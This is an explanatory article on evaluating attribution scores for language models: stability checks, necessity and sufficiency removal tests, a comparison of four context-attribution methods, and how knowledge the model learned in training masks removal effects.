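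Achara and colleagues set thresholds for agreement between repeated calculations. In a check on four synthetic questions, they required a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 between token rankings and a median overlap of at least 0.80 among the top 20 tokens. For Llama 2 on the medical questions, they required 0.90 for the ranking of whole sections, such as the question and each answer option, and 0.75 for the top-20 overlap. They call these operational choices. The overlap thresholds don't transfer to short prompts, because two random rankings of a 25-token prompt share 80% of their top 20 tokens on average.

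A ranking can be stable even when the values behind it are inaccurate. In the synthetic check, taking more samples barely changed the token order, with a median correlation of 0.995. But the contributions should have added up to the difference in uncertainty that they explained, and the median error was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the tolerance of 0.01. With an error that large, a reader couldn't trust statements such as "this word contributes twice as much as that one".

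### Removing the top tokens, then keeping only them

Even reliable scores that agree can all be wrong about the model. To test them, an experimenter removes the k highest-ranked tokens and measures the damage, then runs the model with only those tokens. The first run tests whether they are necessary and the second whether they are sufficient. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines both results as drops in the log-probability of the original answer:

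drop after removal = ln P(answer | full prompt) − ln P(answer | prompt without the top k)

drop after keeping = ln P(answer | full prompt) − ln P(answer | top k only)

If a ranking is good, removing its top tokens lowers the log probability of the model's answer a lot, and keeping only those tokens lowers it little. Suppose the model answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.9. Removing the top two tokens by weight lowers this to 0.1, and keeping only those two gives 0.8, so the drops in natural-log probability are 2.20 and 0.12. For the top two by cosine, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.2, and the drops are 0.06 and 1.50. The top two positions by weight would then be more important for this prompt than the top two by cosine, however well the two scores correlate over the rest.

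The experimenter should test every score with the same k and the same kind of replacement, since the results depend on both. Testing the removal KL with new replacements avoids giving it an advantage. If the experimenter reused the replacements that produced the score, a word that happened to disrupt the model's output would raise both the token's score and the test result.

The effect of removing a token also needs a baseline, because removing almost any token has some effect. Achara and colleagues set the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and compared the effect with the average over 20 random draws from the eligible tokens. Zeroing the top token changed the classifier's uncertainty by 0.038 more than this average with SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, and by 0.045 more with Llama 2 7B. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

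The random tokens in this test could be any kind of word from anywhere in the question and answer options. A score that only ranked nouns above words like "the" might therefore pass. Drawing the random tokens from the same part of the prompt and the same class of words as the tokens they are compared with would make the test harder and more informative.

### A hidden-state score tested against removals

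Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran a larger test of this kind on four methods that score passages in a prompt. Three of them change the prompt and measure the probability of the answer:

- ContextCite removes random halves of the context many times and fits a score for each passage, so that the scores add up to the observed log-probabilities as closely as possible.
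- AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time.
- TracLLM splits the context repeatedly, keeps the most influential parts, and scores them both by removal and by their effect when they are the only context.

The fourth, TokenShapley, uses hidden states instead. The researchers tested each method by removing various combinations of passages and checking whether its scores predicted which removals would lower the answer's log-probability most. With Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with text passages, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.83 for ContextCite, 0.82 for AttriBoT, 0.80 for TracLLM and 0.16 for TokenShapley. With the same model on four other datasets, TokenShapley's correlations were between 0.12 and 0.43.

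This test favours methods that remove text. ContextCite fits its scores to predict the effects of random removals, and the test measures how well they do so. Trinh and colleagues make this point, and add that another common test, which removes the highest-scoring passage, closely matches what AttriBoT calculates. The low figure for TokenShapley shows that its scores are a poor substitute for removal scores on these data, but they may still find the passages whose content resembles the answer.

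TokenShapley also adds several steps to a cosine score. In the version Trinh and colleagues describe, it first calculates the cosine distance between the last-layer state of each answer token and that of every context token. It then treats the context tokens as neighbours that vote on the answer token, with closer ones counting for more, and gives each a Shapley value for its contribution to the vote. Finally, it sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest for each passage, which may favour long passages. Any of these steps could lower the correlation. The paper's discussion groups TokenShapley with methods that remove text, but TokenShapley only leaves neighbours out of the vote and never runs the model on a shortened prompt.

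The result also depends on the model and the type of test. With Qwen3 8B on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, removing TokenShapley's top five passages lowered the log-probability by 140, compared with 120 for ContextCite's. But ContextCite was better at predicting the effects of different removals (0.96 compared with 0.56). A method can identify an important group of passages without accurately estimating how much each one matters.

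### When the model already knows the answer

Even when no text is repeated, removing a passage can have little effect if the model learned the same fact in training. Suppose the model answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.99 when a document names Italy's capital, and 0.97 without the document. The drop in log-probability is 0.02. A model that didn't know the answer might fall from 0.99 to 0.05, a drop of 2.99, although the document supports the answer equally well in both cases.

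Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on texts about computer security. Without any context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on related multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. After fine-tuning, the scores from the three methods that measure the answer's log-probability shifted towards lower values, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. A similarity score can stay high whether or not the model uses the text, so TokenShapley's stability isn't necessarily an advantage.

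The order of the passages also changed. The rank-biased overlap (p = 0.5) between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56. Each context had six passages, and two random orders of six have an expected overlap of about 0.33 at this setting, so the lowest figures are barely above chance. Running each method twice on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference comes from noise rather than from the new knowledge.

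The researchers also measured necessity and sufficiency by accuracy. They removed or kept the top one, two or three passages and expressed the result as a share of the accuracy that the full context had added. These figures may be unreliable, at least for Llama. All 18 Llama figures for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one-eighth after rounding, which suggests that the full context changed the number of correct answers by only about eight, in a benchmark of 1,987 questions. One or two changed answers could therefore reverse the order of the methods. Some results are also the opposite of what one would expect. Removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the added accuracy, while removing its top two eliminated only 38%.

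A removal score near zero therefore doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats something the model learned in training. When the researchers tried to use the scores to separate passages in the fine-tuning texts from new ones, no method did much better than guessing, and the best result for Llama was 52%. Two simple runs give more information for a single prompt. The first leaves out the document, to check whether the model still gives the same answer. The second changes the document to state that Italy's capital is Milan. If the answer changes to "Milan", the passage does affect the answer, even though deleting it had no effect.

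### What to test next

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All scores agree, but only with template tokens included | Both ends of the prompt have similar scores in every prompt | Compare the ordinary words alone, after subtracting the average score at each position |
| Agreement falls sharply after controlling for position | The scores rise together along the prompt, or the late states really do contain more | Move the important words to the beginning |
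| Weights and cosines agree, injection KL doesn't | The state has the wrong length, or it resembles the patch vector in directions that hardly affect the output | Rescale the state to the length of the patch vector and inject it again |
| Cosine is high and injection KL is good, but the weight is near zero | Other positions supply the same information, as in the three-token example | Retrain the network several times and look for weight that moves between these positions |
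| Injection KL is good, removal KL is low | Another token or position can take over | Remove both together |
| Removal KL is high, injection KL is poor | The token works only in combination, or its removal broke the sentence or chat format | Inject it with a second token, and replace it with a word of the same grammatical type |
| Spearman is high, top-k overlap is low | The scores agree on unimportant tokens, or the top tokens are nearly tied | Repeat each score and check whether its own top tokens stay the same |
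| Top-k overlap is high, Spearman is low | The order of the low-scoring tokens is mostly noise | Compare only tokens whose effects exceed the variation between repeats |
| Similarity to the answer is high, removal has no effect | The prompt repeats the information, the model knows it from training, or the text only resembles the answer | Ask without the text, then with a changed fact |
| A score disagrees with its own repeats | Too few replacements or samples, or interchangeable tokens | Average more repeats and report ties |
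| All scores agree, but removing the top tokens does no more than removing random ones | The scores share an input or a bias | Shuffle the weights to find the built-in agreement, then remove larger groups of tokens |
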